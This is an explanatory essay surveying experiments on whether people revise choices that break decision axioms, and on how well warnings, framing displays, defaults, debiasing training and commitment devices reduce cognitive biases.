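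The number of switchers shows how the overall mix of choices changed, which depends on how many people were available to switch, while the switching rate shows how often an argument persuaded someone who read it. At the rates in this experiment, equal numbers would switch in each direction when about 42 percent of people broke the principle. The group happened to start at 41 percent, so the total could not have changed much.

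Savage's higher rate comes partly from people who started with the reverse pattern, which has no known defense and which they probably had no reason to choose. They made up half of the 32 people his argument persuaded, and at least 59 percent of those who started with that pattern moved to the principle. The published totals imply that 33 to 42 people started with the Allais pattern, and 16 of them, or 38 to 48 percent, moved to the principle. So Savage's argument did only slightly better than Allais's when each had to overcome choices that someone might defend.

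This also explains why the second choices favored the Allais pattern over its reverse by 50 to 11, even though the first choices didn't reliably favor it. Savage's argument eliminated many of the reverse violations, and Allais's argument persuaded more people to adopt his pattern.

Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that breaking the principle can be reasonable. Fifty people finished with the Allais pattern, but 31 of them had started by following the principle and had just read an argument for breaking it, without seeing the argument for following it. The best evidence comes from only 17 people, who chose the Allais pattern, read Savage's argument and chose the same pattern again. They come closest to meeting Gilboa's test, in which a person hears the analysis and is content to keep choosing the same way, but the experiment did not check whether they had understood what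 they read.

Some people may have switched to please the economists. Humphrey and Kruse reply that if people were simply obeying, they would have followed both arguments equally often. This rules out obedience as the whole explanation, but a minority could still have switched out of politeness after reading either argument. An earlier experiment in Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis provides better evidence. One group read only the argument against their choices, and another read both arguments. The two groups were about equally likely to switch.

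These results are fairly close to Nielsen and Rehbeck's, though researchers often contrast the two. At Ohio State, people changed their lottery choices in about a third of the cases where those choices conflicted with independence. In Osnabrück, just over half of those who violated the sure-thing principle switched to following it after an argument. The studies counted different things, and the Osnabrück participants had no rule they could drop, but violators there changed their choices at least as readily. Overall compliance did not rise in Osnabrück because Humphrey and Kruse also argued with people who already followed the principle, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not do.

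The pair planned to extend the method to the common ratio effect, another pattern Allais made famous. A person might prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second problem is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so under expected utility the preference should stay the same. Their follow-up paper, *The Normative Force of Savage's Axiom and the Allais Paradoxes* (2025), reached a similar result. Herweg and colleagues summarize both papers as finding that participants often kept the choices that broke the axiom.

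### Does understanding lead to acceptance?

According to Ellsberg, Raiffa concluded from the urn problems that people needed more drill in the axioms. Slovic and Tversky turned this kind of idea into the hypothesis that the better people understand an axiom, the readier they are to accept it. If so, many people who stand by their violations have not yet understood the axiom. An adviser could then use the choices of those who understand it best as a guide to what the others would want if they understood it too.

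Stanovich and West (1999) tested the idea on several problems from research on biases, in *Discrepancies between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle*. They first checked whether people with higher cognitive ability and a stronger habit of reflection gave the standard answer more often, as they should if understanding leads to acceptance. They also gave people an argument for the standard answer and an argument against it, then set the problem again. If the idea is right, more people should move toward the standard answer than away from it.

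The results fit the hypothesis on some problems but not on others. Stanovich and West took the mismatches seriously. If careful thinkers don't favor the textbook answer, and hearing a fair case for it doesn't persuade people, that answer may be based on the wrong standard.

Their method has an advantage over giving each person one argument, because a person who wants to please the experimenter can't tell which side to take. One weakness is that people who score high on ability tests may recognize the answer an expert would mark as correct without accepting the rule behind it.

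The hypothesis is poorly supported for the sure-thing principle and its counterpart, independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored well on cognitive reflection dropped independence more often than those who scored badly. In the Osnabrück study, arguments moved as many people away from the sure-thing principle as toward it. The hypothesis is better supported for the reverse pattern, which most people abandoned after reading a reason to do so.

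Bayle and colleagues suggested that people in the Ohio State study may not have seen how they broke the harder axioms. That explanation is less convincing for Osnabrück, where the argument was about the two choices in front of the reader and the display lined up the tickets so that the shared ones were easy to find. Even so, 28 of the 60 people who read Savage's argument kept breaking the principle.

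### Looking again without an argument

An experimenter can also let people reconsider their choices without mentioning any rules. People then have no expert whose approval they might want, though being asked again can itself suggest that their first answer was wrong.

In *Revealing Risky Mistakes through Revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) gave people a second chance at decisions about risk. If the options and the person's information are the same both times, a change of choice suggests that at least one of the two answers did not express a settled preference. Herweg and colleagues cite this study and several others that let people revisit lottery choices, and report that reconsidering generally makes choices more consistent with expected utility theory. So people can move toward the theory without anyone arguing for it. The direction of the changes matters because people who changed their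 answers at random would have no particular tendency to become more consistent.

People can also change their minds within seconds. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) followed people's choices as they formed to see what happened to the attraction effect. This is the tendency to favor an option when a similar but clearly worse one, called a decoy, appears beside it.

The participants had a budget for buying a fixed amount of gasoline and kept whatever they didn't spend. Each offer gave a quantity and a total price but no price per liter. Suppose one offer is 10 liters for €14 and another is 15 liters for €20. The second is cheaper per liter, but seeing this takes some arithmetic. Adding a decoy of 9 liters for €14, which is plainly worse than the first offer, can make the first offer look like the best of the three.

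Gaudeul and Crosetto ran one experiment with 111 people, mostly students, and another with 198 people from the general population. Participants had a reason to choose quickly, but they could change their choice as often as they liked until time ran out. In both experiments, the attraction effect was strong in the first few seconds and then declined over about 20 seconds, disappearing in one and falling to about a third of its peak in the other.

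The decoy effect declined for two reasons. Some people first picked the offer that the decoy made look attractive, then switched to the better one. Others waited longer before choosing anything and were less prone to the effect from the start. The falling average therefore overstates how many people corrected themselves.

The timing may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. When experimenters limited people to a few seconds, the attraction effect grew as the limit rose from one second to five, or from two to eight. Those limits may have been too short to show the effect's later decline.

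The effect remained large in one case, when the two main offers cost the same per liter. Switching would have gained people nothing, so thinking longer gave them no reason to do it. Most earlier research on the attraction effect used options that people valued about equally, which may have made the bias seem harder to correct than it is.

Everybody in this task wanted cheap gasoline and one offer was usually cheapest, so the experimenters could tell which choices were errors. Nobody can calculate the right choice between two apartments in the same way. Still, the result fits the Ohio State experiment, where people corrected most of their conflicts with the irrelevant alternatives axiom. The experimenters there had also used a kind of decoy to provoke those conflicts.

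### Repetition and feedback

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, had people make Allais-type choices repeatedly. One group received no feedback, so they could learn only by thinking about the problem again. After each choice, the other group saw what their chosen lottery had paid. Choices converged on expected utility in the group with feedback and moved less in the group without it.

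It isn't clear what the participants learned from the feedback. They already knew the odds, so seeing a lottery pay nothing gave them no new information about its chances the next time. Experiencing the failures, as well as reading about them, may have given them a better feel for what an 80 percent chance is like, in which case their later choices were better informed. But they may also have been reacting to recent wins and losses, and regret over a lost bet doesn't count in Gilboa's test.

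More experience doesn't always bring people closer to the axioms either. In *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) studied people who traded lotteries in repeated experimental markets. What people learned depended on the kind of market they traded in. If one sort of experience removes a bias and another produces one, we need a reason other than experience itself to prefer the later choices.

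### People who vary their answers on purpose

All of these studies treat a changed answer as a sign that something happened between the two choices, such as the person noticing an error or giving in to an argument. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, showed that people may change their answers even when nothing like this has happened.

In one experiment, people made the same choices between two lotteries several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments, so a person might have forgotten the first answer or grown tired. Others came one right after another, and the experimenters announced them in advance. A large majority of people still gave different answers to the same question at least once. They did this mainly when neither lottery was clearly better, and rarely when one was. Some were even willing to pay a small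 fee to have a coin decide for them.

Forgetting can't explain why people changed their choices when the same question was repeated immediately, and a person who pays for a coin toss evidently wants one. Many of these people seem to have varied their choices deliberately, as a diner who can't decide between two dishes might alternate between them.

Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two lotteries is never worth paying for. If lottery A is worth 10 to someone and lottery B is worth 8, a fair toss between them is worth 9, so the person should just take A. If both are worth 10, the toss is also worth 10, so there is still no reason to pay for it. Someone who strictly prefers the toss to either lottery violates the independence axiom, apparently on purpose.

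Deliberate variation makes experiments on revision hard to interpret. Suppose a person likes both lotteries in a problem and picks the safe one the first time and the risky one the second. An experimenter who presented an argument in between will count the switch as persuasion, while one who presented nothing may count it as a corrected mistake. The person might say that both answers were right and that a third could have gone either way. Deliberate variation could also partly explain why the Cornell students chose much more consistently within a session than between sessions.

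Noise alone does not explain the Allais pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues developed a method for separating preferences from noise in repeated choices without assuming a particular theory of either. Some individual choices may be close to random, but in their data people systematically preferred the pattern in both the Allais problem and the related common ratio problem, and noise could not account for this.

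Placebo pairs like those that Benjamin and colleagues used at Cornell can show how much people's answers vary when they have nothing to correct. The Osnabrück experiment had only a partial check for this. Of the 87 people who started by following the principle, just two moved to the reverse pattern, which nobody had recommended. But someone who was wavering between the safe and the risky lottery could as easily have switched to the Allais pattern and been counted among the 31 whom Allais seems to have persuaded. Humphrey and Kruse would have needed another group that made the two choices twice, with nothing to read in between, to know how many of the 31 switched this way.

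## Do warnings and training reduce bias?

In the experiments so far, people reconsidered choices they had already made. Teachers and advisers often want to reach people before a bias affects the choice. Take the savings client who refused a plan worded as a pay cut, then accepted it in gentler words. Her assistant could just name the bias, by telling her that wording sways people's decisions. It could warn her, as she reads the offer, that the word "cut" may be swaying her. It could show her both descriptions on one screen. Or it could train her with an hour of practice problems and feedback on her answers.

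Quick methods, such as naming a bias in a sentence, do little to reduce at least one well-known bias. Training takes longer and can last a semester.

### Warnings about anchors

Anchoring is the influence of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant to the question. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked 408 psychology students to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed, a subject all of them had said they knew little about. A control group only gave an estimate. The others first copied down an ID number and, in most cases, judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Several groups also read a warning that a number in one's head can affect later answers, and a request not to let this happen.

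The control group guessed 219 on average. Students who read an accurate warning that a large number would push their answers up still averaged between 487 and 539, depending on the warning's form and timing. One group first gave estimates averaging 745, then read the warning and could revise them. They lowered their answers, but not to the control group's level.

The students were apparently trying to follow the advice. The experimenters falsely told one group that a large number would push answers down, and that group's average was 641, higher than in the groups that got the correct warning. The students seem to have corrected for whichever bias they were told about, without being able to detect the actual one. Wilson and colleagues argue that to remove a bias, a person has to know that it has occurred, want to correct it, have enough control over her answer, and know the direction and size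 of the error. None of these warnings gave the size.

Rewarding accuracy didn't help much either. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, the most accurate answer to one question won dinner for two. The anchor raised estimates whether the prize depended on the physician question or on a later one about varieties of rice. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction, but the prize plainly didn't eliminate the effect. Knowledge helped more. When students drew the number 1,930 and then guessed how many countries belonged to the United Nations, the number had less effect on those who knew more about the subject.

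People also supply their own anchors. For example, a person who is asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, knowing that the answer must be later, and work forward. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that warnings and financial incentives changed estimates of this kind but not those that followed a number from the experimenter. They think people deliberately move away from their own anchor but stop too soon, so extra effort moves them further from it. A number from someone else makes them think of facts that fit it, and thinking harder about those facts helps little.

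Other researchers dispute this explanation. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued that people also adjust from numbers an experimenter gives them, and that motivation helps when they are sure which direction to adjust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in only one direction, which is a problem for the idea that people stop adjusting too soon. If Simmons and colleagues are right, telling people "your answer is probably too high" should help more than telling them "be careful", at least if they have reason to believe it.

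### Seeing the bias in other people

After making their estimates, the 408 students rated how much the ID number had affected them and others. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated themselves 5.23 on average and others 5.53. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see a bias in others but not in oneself.

Some people are less biased than average, so a person who rates herself that way may be correct. But the students who said that the number had no effect on them guessed 365 physicians on average, compared with 219 in the control group. People did have a little insight, since those who reported more influence tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only 0.26.

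Students' ratings of other people varied with the warning they had read, but their ratings of themselves did not. General information about biases is a weak remedy because a person can accept all of it and still see no need to correct her own answer. She may not discover the need through introspection either, because she remembers thinking about doctors and the size of the town, and her estimate seems to her to have come from those thoughts.

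Offering a prize may add to this confidence. Students who competed for a dinner prize on the physician question rated themselves less affected than others, while those whose prize depended on the rice question rated themselves more affected. The anchor did not appear to have less effect on the first group. But only 22 students had an anchor to rate, so the difference in ratings needs confirming.

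Experimenters can try to overcome the blind spot by showing people their own bias. *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* describes a randomized experiment with 1,026 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Some went through a demonstration meant to reveal their own bias before seeing true and false news about American politics. They reported fewer false memories than the control group, particularly of stories that suited their side. The effect was somewhat stronger in people who had experienced their own bias during the demonstration, but it also appeared in those who hadn't, so that experience can't fully explain it.

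### Both descriptions at once

With framing effects, a person doesn't have to sense the bias from within. An experimenter can show her two answers that don't match.

The best-known example concerns a disease that will kill 600 people. In one version, Program A will save 200 of them, and Program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other, 400 people will die under Program A, and Program B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The two versions describe the same outcomes. But when LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave the problem to Princeton students in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, 28 percent chose the risky program in the "saved" version and 68 percent in the "die" version.

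Half of the students in that study had to give reasons for their choices, but this didn't make them less susceptible, on this problem or on six others. Students who enjoyed hard thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, were no less susceptible either. In a second study, each student answered both versions. Those who enjoyed thinking were just as susceptible to whichever version they saw first, but they were more consistent across the two. Careful thought seems to help only when people see both versions and have a chance to notice the conflict.

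Giving consistent answers to two versions of a problem is an improvement only if the person thinks both versions deserve the same answer. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 psychology students answer nine pairs of problems, with the problems in each pair separated. The students then saw each pair together and said whether the situations "should be treated the same way or differently".

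| What differed between the versions | Answered differently | Said the answers should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline: surcharge for credit or discount for cash | 23% | 0% |
| Disease: lives saved or lives lost | 65% | 10% |
| Finishing a very rich cheesecake: paid for or free | 39% | 23% |
| Restaurant wine: $5 markup or $5 fee for bringing your own | 58% | 36% |
| Late appetizer: waiter forgot it or kitchen is busy | 80% | 36% |
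| Driving to save $5: on a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
| Price for a beer: from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
| Tennis with a painful elbow: paid to join a club or didn't | 77% | 73% |
| Old wine: price to sell your bottle or to buy one | 77% | 80% |

(Frisch's text gives 80 percent for the tennis problem and, in one place, 90 percent for the beer. The figures here are from her table, and they agree with the averages she reports for each type of problem.)

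Frisch calls it a true framing effect when people answer two versions of a problem differently but agree that they should treat them the same, and a pseudo framing effect when they stand by the difference. The disease problem is the clearest example of a true framing effect. 65 percent answered the versions differently and only 10 percent thought they should, so at least 55 percent answered differently without thinking they should. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only 4 percent for the tennis problem.

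The gasoline and disease problems are also the only pairs that describe the same situation in different words. In the others, the situation itself changes, such as who owns the wine or who is to blame for the delay. Standard economic theory treats those changes as irrelevant to the decision, but many of the students evidently disagreed. With 31 students, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 10 and 80 percent is hard to attribute to chance.

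Frisch didn't ask the students to revise anything, and she left open which of two conflicting answers shows what a person prefers.

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that people always have a definite preference to find. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which she would stop buying. If she buys it for $15 under one description and refuses under another, neither choice goes against anything she wants. She isn't indifferent in the economist's sense, because an indifferent person would switch for an extra cent and she might not.

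They also point out that descriptions with the same literal meaning can carry different information. A doctor who says that 85 percent of patients survive a treatment may be more hopeful about it than one who says that 15 percent die, and a patient could reasonably respond to that hint. When an experimenter shows both wordings together, the hint disappears. A patient who then gives the same answer to both may be responding to the loss of that hint rather than correcting an earlier error.

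McKenzie and colleagues report recent findings that people often don't consider it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that arguments on either side barely change their views. This seems to conflict with the disease row in Frisch's table, but the two questions aren't quite the same. A person can think that two versions deserve the same treatment without thinking it unreasonable for someone to treat them differently.

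### Defaults that people know about

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite a study in which university employees were 36 percent more likely to get a flu shot if they were emailed an appointment they could cancel than if they were emailed a link for booking one.

Telling people about a default did not remove its effect in two studies. If defaults worked only without people's knowledge, as critics complain, disclosure should have weakened them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues used hypothetical advance directives, the documents in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. They told some people about the default option before they completed the form, and told others afterward and let them revise their answers. The default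 still influenced what people chose. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues found that a default raised the amount of money people in a laboratory contributed to climate protection. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly reduce the effect.

These results are a fairly good answer to the charge of secrecy, but weaker evidence of what people want. A person may keep the default after disclosure because she approves of it and would have picked it unprompted, or because she took it as sensible advice. She may be indifferent or, like the buyer of the hat, have no settled ranking of the options. She may also want the other option but fail to switch out of inertia.

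Comparing groups gives a partial answer. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group a form with comfort care already selected and the other half a form with life-prolonging treatment selected. After disclosure, 60 percent of the first half and 40 percent of the second end up with comfort care. The halves should want the same things on average, so at least 20 percent of people would have ended up with whichever option their form selected. Their final choices can't reveal a firm prior preference. But nobody can tell who these people are, or whether they trusted the form, didn't mind either option or just never got around to changing it. Likewise, if the savings assistant enrolled its client by default, told her so and heard nothing, it couldn't tell what her silence meant.

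### Practice and feedback

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 randomized trials of training, the most expensive of these remedies. The trials included 10,941 students. Across the 41 studies that could be combined, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control conditions (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This means that the average trained student does better than about 60 percent of untrained students, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. The true effect may be smaller, because all of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods and there was some sign that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

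The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), which announced the review, said that training can reverse erroneous thinking, a generous description of an effect this size. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account of the project by members of the team, calls the effects modest. It adds that games worked better than lectures, that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time, and that overconfidence responded well to feedback. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favoring evidence for existing beliefs, hardly changed.

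Some individual studies report much larger effects, including on confirmation bias. In a study funded by an American intelligence research agency, Morewedge and colleagues had people either watch a 30-minute video about three biases or play a detective game for about an hour that tempted them into the same biases. After each level of the game, players learned how biased their decisions had been and worked through practice problems. The researchers tested everyone before training, immediately afterward, and again weeks later. That last test came after 8 weeks for the first three biases below and after 12 weeks for the others. The table shows how far bias fell from its starting level, in standard deviations.

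| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Blaming character for what the situation caused | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think and feel as you do | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

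Most of these effects are several times the review's average, but they come from comparing the same people before and after training. No group went untrained, so part of the improvement could come from practice at taking the tests. Judging by resemblance fell the most here, although Swaryandini and colleagues list it among the biases that seem difficult to overcome. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game did better than the video on most of the biases, but not on anchoring.

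The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognize biases. In the first experiment, scores on a 100-point recognition test rose from about 35 to 69 after the video and from about 36 to 59 after the game. Yet the people who had played the game gave less biased answers. Recognizing a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, and the game, which gave players feedback on their own errors, was better at teaching them to avoid bias. The large fall in the bias blind spot is also consistent with this.

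Training is of limited use if it helps only with problems that look like the lessons. Morewedge and colleagues found that the game reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't covered, but people knew that their judgment was being tested. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied business students at HEC Paris who signed up to play the same game. Before or after their session, the students also worked on a case in one of their ordinary courses, without being told that the two were connected.

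In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the payoffs favored racing, but a student who compared two graphs, drawn to different scales, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. The researchers modeled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Of the 108 students who hadn't yet trained, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 who had. The journal's abstract reports this as a relative reduction of 19 percent, which matches these figures, but one version of the article gives 29 percent. The benefit did not detectably fade with time. Among students who had trained 11 days before the case, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had trained at least six weeks before. Trained students also wrote down fewer arguments for racing, but not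 significantly more against it.

The students' schedules determined whether they trained before or after the case, so the groups may have differed from the start. Students who trained first scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, but the effect remained after adjusting for this and for grades. Among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, half of those who trained first chose to race, compared with 86 percent of those who trained afterward. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because better students signed up earlier. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that this is a single field experiment and needs repeating. Even if the effect is real, training changed the decision of about 13 in 100 students, and most of those who had trained still made the worse choice.

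Longer courses may reduce bias more. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) followed 397 undergraduates, 113 of whom took a critical thinking class while the rest took other philosophy courses. The class taught five rules, each in two steps. First, the teacher presented an easy case in which most students already followed the rule, and invited them to commit to that rule. For the rest of the semester, students faced harder cases, and the teacher reminded them of their commitment when they broke the rule.

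For four of the rules, errors fell by 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations compared with students in the other courses. Few students broke the fifth rule, about the gambler's fallacy, to begin with. Sixteen months later, on new questions, the differences were still 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations. But only 28 trained students answered that last survey, and each survey had just one question per rule. Students had also chosen their own courses, and one of the researchers taught the class.

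The biggest change concerned sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. Students rated how strong a reason such costs gave for carrying on, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). The trained students' average fell from 5.37 to 1.41 over the semester, while the others stayed at about 5.5. Bishop and colleagues describe the class as helping students apply a rule that they already accepted in easy cases. But 73 percent of Frisch's students, looking at both versions of the tennis problem, had said that paying for the club should make a difference. For students who started out with that view, the class replaced their own standard with a different one, and their grades depended on it. They seem to have kept the new standard, since 16 months later, with no grade at stake, the trained students who replied rated sunk costs at 1.86 on average.

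## Which biases persist in people who call them errors?

A bias can survive in someone who disapproves of it. The savings client, for example, may not notice the bias at work, as when she refuses a plan because of the word "cut" but thinks she refused it on its merits. She may notice the bias but be unable to control it, as when she resolves to save $200 from her next paycheck and then spends it. Or she may notice it and choose not to correct it, as when she is offered two raffle tickets for the one she holds, agrees that two are more likely to win, and keeps hers because it feels lucky.

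Different remedies suit these cases. Seeing both descriptions of the plan could help with the wording, and an automatic transfer on payday could help with the spending. Neither would help with the raffle ticket, nor would a lecture on probability, because she already knows the odds. Any of the three cases could explain the 37 percent of conflicts that people at Ohio State left unchanged, because the experiment recorded what people did but not why.

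### Experts who miss a bias they know about

Many professional philosophers teach the moral puzzles that psychologists use to show that presentation sways people's judgments, so they should be good at noticing when it sways their own. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 academics from other fields.

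Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In the Switch version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

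The order of the cases changed the ratings, especially for Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a move from slightly good to slightly bad. Among people who saw Push and Switch, 24 percent rated the two actions the same when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Push came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Even among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving equal ratings was 26 percent when Switch came first and 56 percent when Push did.

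The same people then answered two problems modeled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. Each person saw one problem with the "saved" wording and the other with the "die" wording. On the first problem they saw, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky program with the "die" wording, and 32 percent did with the "saved" wording. So at least 47 percent of them would have chosen differently if the wording had been different. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

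Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the rest but were just as biased. About 62 percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects of this kind, and 13 percent claimed expertise in them. Neither group was detectably less biased, although the study had too few experts to rule out a modest advantage for them.

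The philosophers saw only one wording of the first problem, so, like LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, they had no conflicting answers to notice. The second problem had the opposite wording, and choices moved closer to an even split, presumably because some people saw the resemblance and tried to answer both problems the same way.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman use that shift to argue against one defense of the framing effect, which is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", making the safe program a sensible choice under that wording. If so, the wording should have affected answers to the second problem as much as answers to the first. The reply has some force, though a person might have read the words this way and still wanted her second answer to match her first.

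A larger gap is that nobody asked the philosophers whether order and wording should affect their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed they would say no. That is probably right for wording, since few of Frisch's students defended answering the two versions of the disease problem differently. It is less clear for order, because someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a boxcar may notice a similarity to diverting the boxcar that she would otherwise have missed, and she might consider that learning.

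The principles people accept can shift as well. At the end, participants said whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done face to face. Among philosophers, 22 percent of those who had seen Push called it better, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen Drop. In an earlier study by the same pair, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The larger study did not reproduce that result. Still, if an experimenter identifies errors by asking people for their rules, the last example they read may have influenced their answers.

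Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The disease-type wording had the largest effect, and it was the only one that clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople's answers to a question about a shark attack also depended on whether it mentioned the swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed. This hints that experts are better at resisting simple wording tricks, but Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the shark result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

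### Knowing about a habit and failing to stop

People who spend too long on their phones usually don't need anyone to point it out. Economists describe such lapses with a model of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual version, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by some number below 1, called beta. (The model also includes ordinary discounting for delay, which the example below leaves out.)

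Suppose someone's beta is 0.7. Watching an hour of videos tomorrow night would give her 10 units of enjoyment and 12 units of discomfort from tiredness the day after. Today, both lie in the future, so she multiplies each by 0.7, compares 7 with 8.4, and plans to go to bed early. Tomorrow night, the enjoyment counts for the full 10 and the tiredness still counts for only 8.4, so she watches the videos, although she has learned nothing new. Her own plan is the standard she fails to meet, and she can foresee all of this without changing how much the enjoyment or the tiredness will count tomorrow night.

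A person who foresees it may want a commitment device, something that restricts her later choices or penalizes them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered one to American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. About 2,000 people installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

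A randomly chosen group could use the study's app to set a daily time limit for each of six kinds of app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78 percent of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, a 16 percent reduction.

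A separate random draw determined which participants would be paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. The lower use weakened the habit, and after the payments stopped they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. If habits played no part, the effect of the limits would be a conservative estimate of how much use comes from poor self-control. But giving in today makes use more tempting tomorrow, so removing all such lapses should reduce use by more in the long run. Their main estimate of that long-run reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. The 22-minute effect of the limits comes directly from comparing randomly assigned groups, while the 48-minute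 estimate depends on assumptions, including how quickly habits fade.

Participants mostly anticipated their lapses. People in the comparison group underestimated their use over the following weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. If the main problem were that people didn't foresee their lapses, their predictions should have been much further off.

People also vary widely around the average. In a policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 42 percent of participants did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. In the model, poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A phone that imposed the same limit on everyone would therefore override some people's preferences, even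 though it would correct for poor self-control in others.

The participants had volunteered for a study of screen time, and the surveys guided them to set limits that matched the use they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The study took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms.

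The 2026 brief cites a 2025 experiment in which an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a well-being index by about 0.05 standard deviations. In the original study, the payments improved a similar index by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits by a statistically insignificant 0.04. People who used the apps less reported losing less sleep and finding it easier to put the phone down, so they seem to have corrected something they disliked without becoming much happier.

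### When people sign up for anything

Someone with no self-control problem has little reason to pay for a lock on her own phone, so economists have often treated demand for commitment devices as strong evidence that people know they have such a problem. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this inference in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people.

The researchers offered contracts that penalized people for going to the gym too rarely. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. The researchers also offered contracts that penalized people for going too often, and about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Someone who struggles to get to the gym has no reason to accept a penalty for going, so people who took both may have misunderstood the offer, guessed carelessly at its value, or agreed because someone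 from a research project had suggested it.

Carrera and colleagues also used other measures of the gap between people's plans and their behavior, and found that these had little connection with who signed up. When they gave people information that made them more aware of this gap, demand for the contracts fell. If the contracts had mainly attracted people who knew their own weakness, greater awareness should have raised demand. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance.

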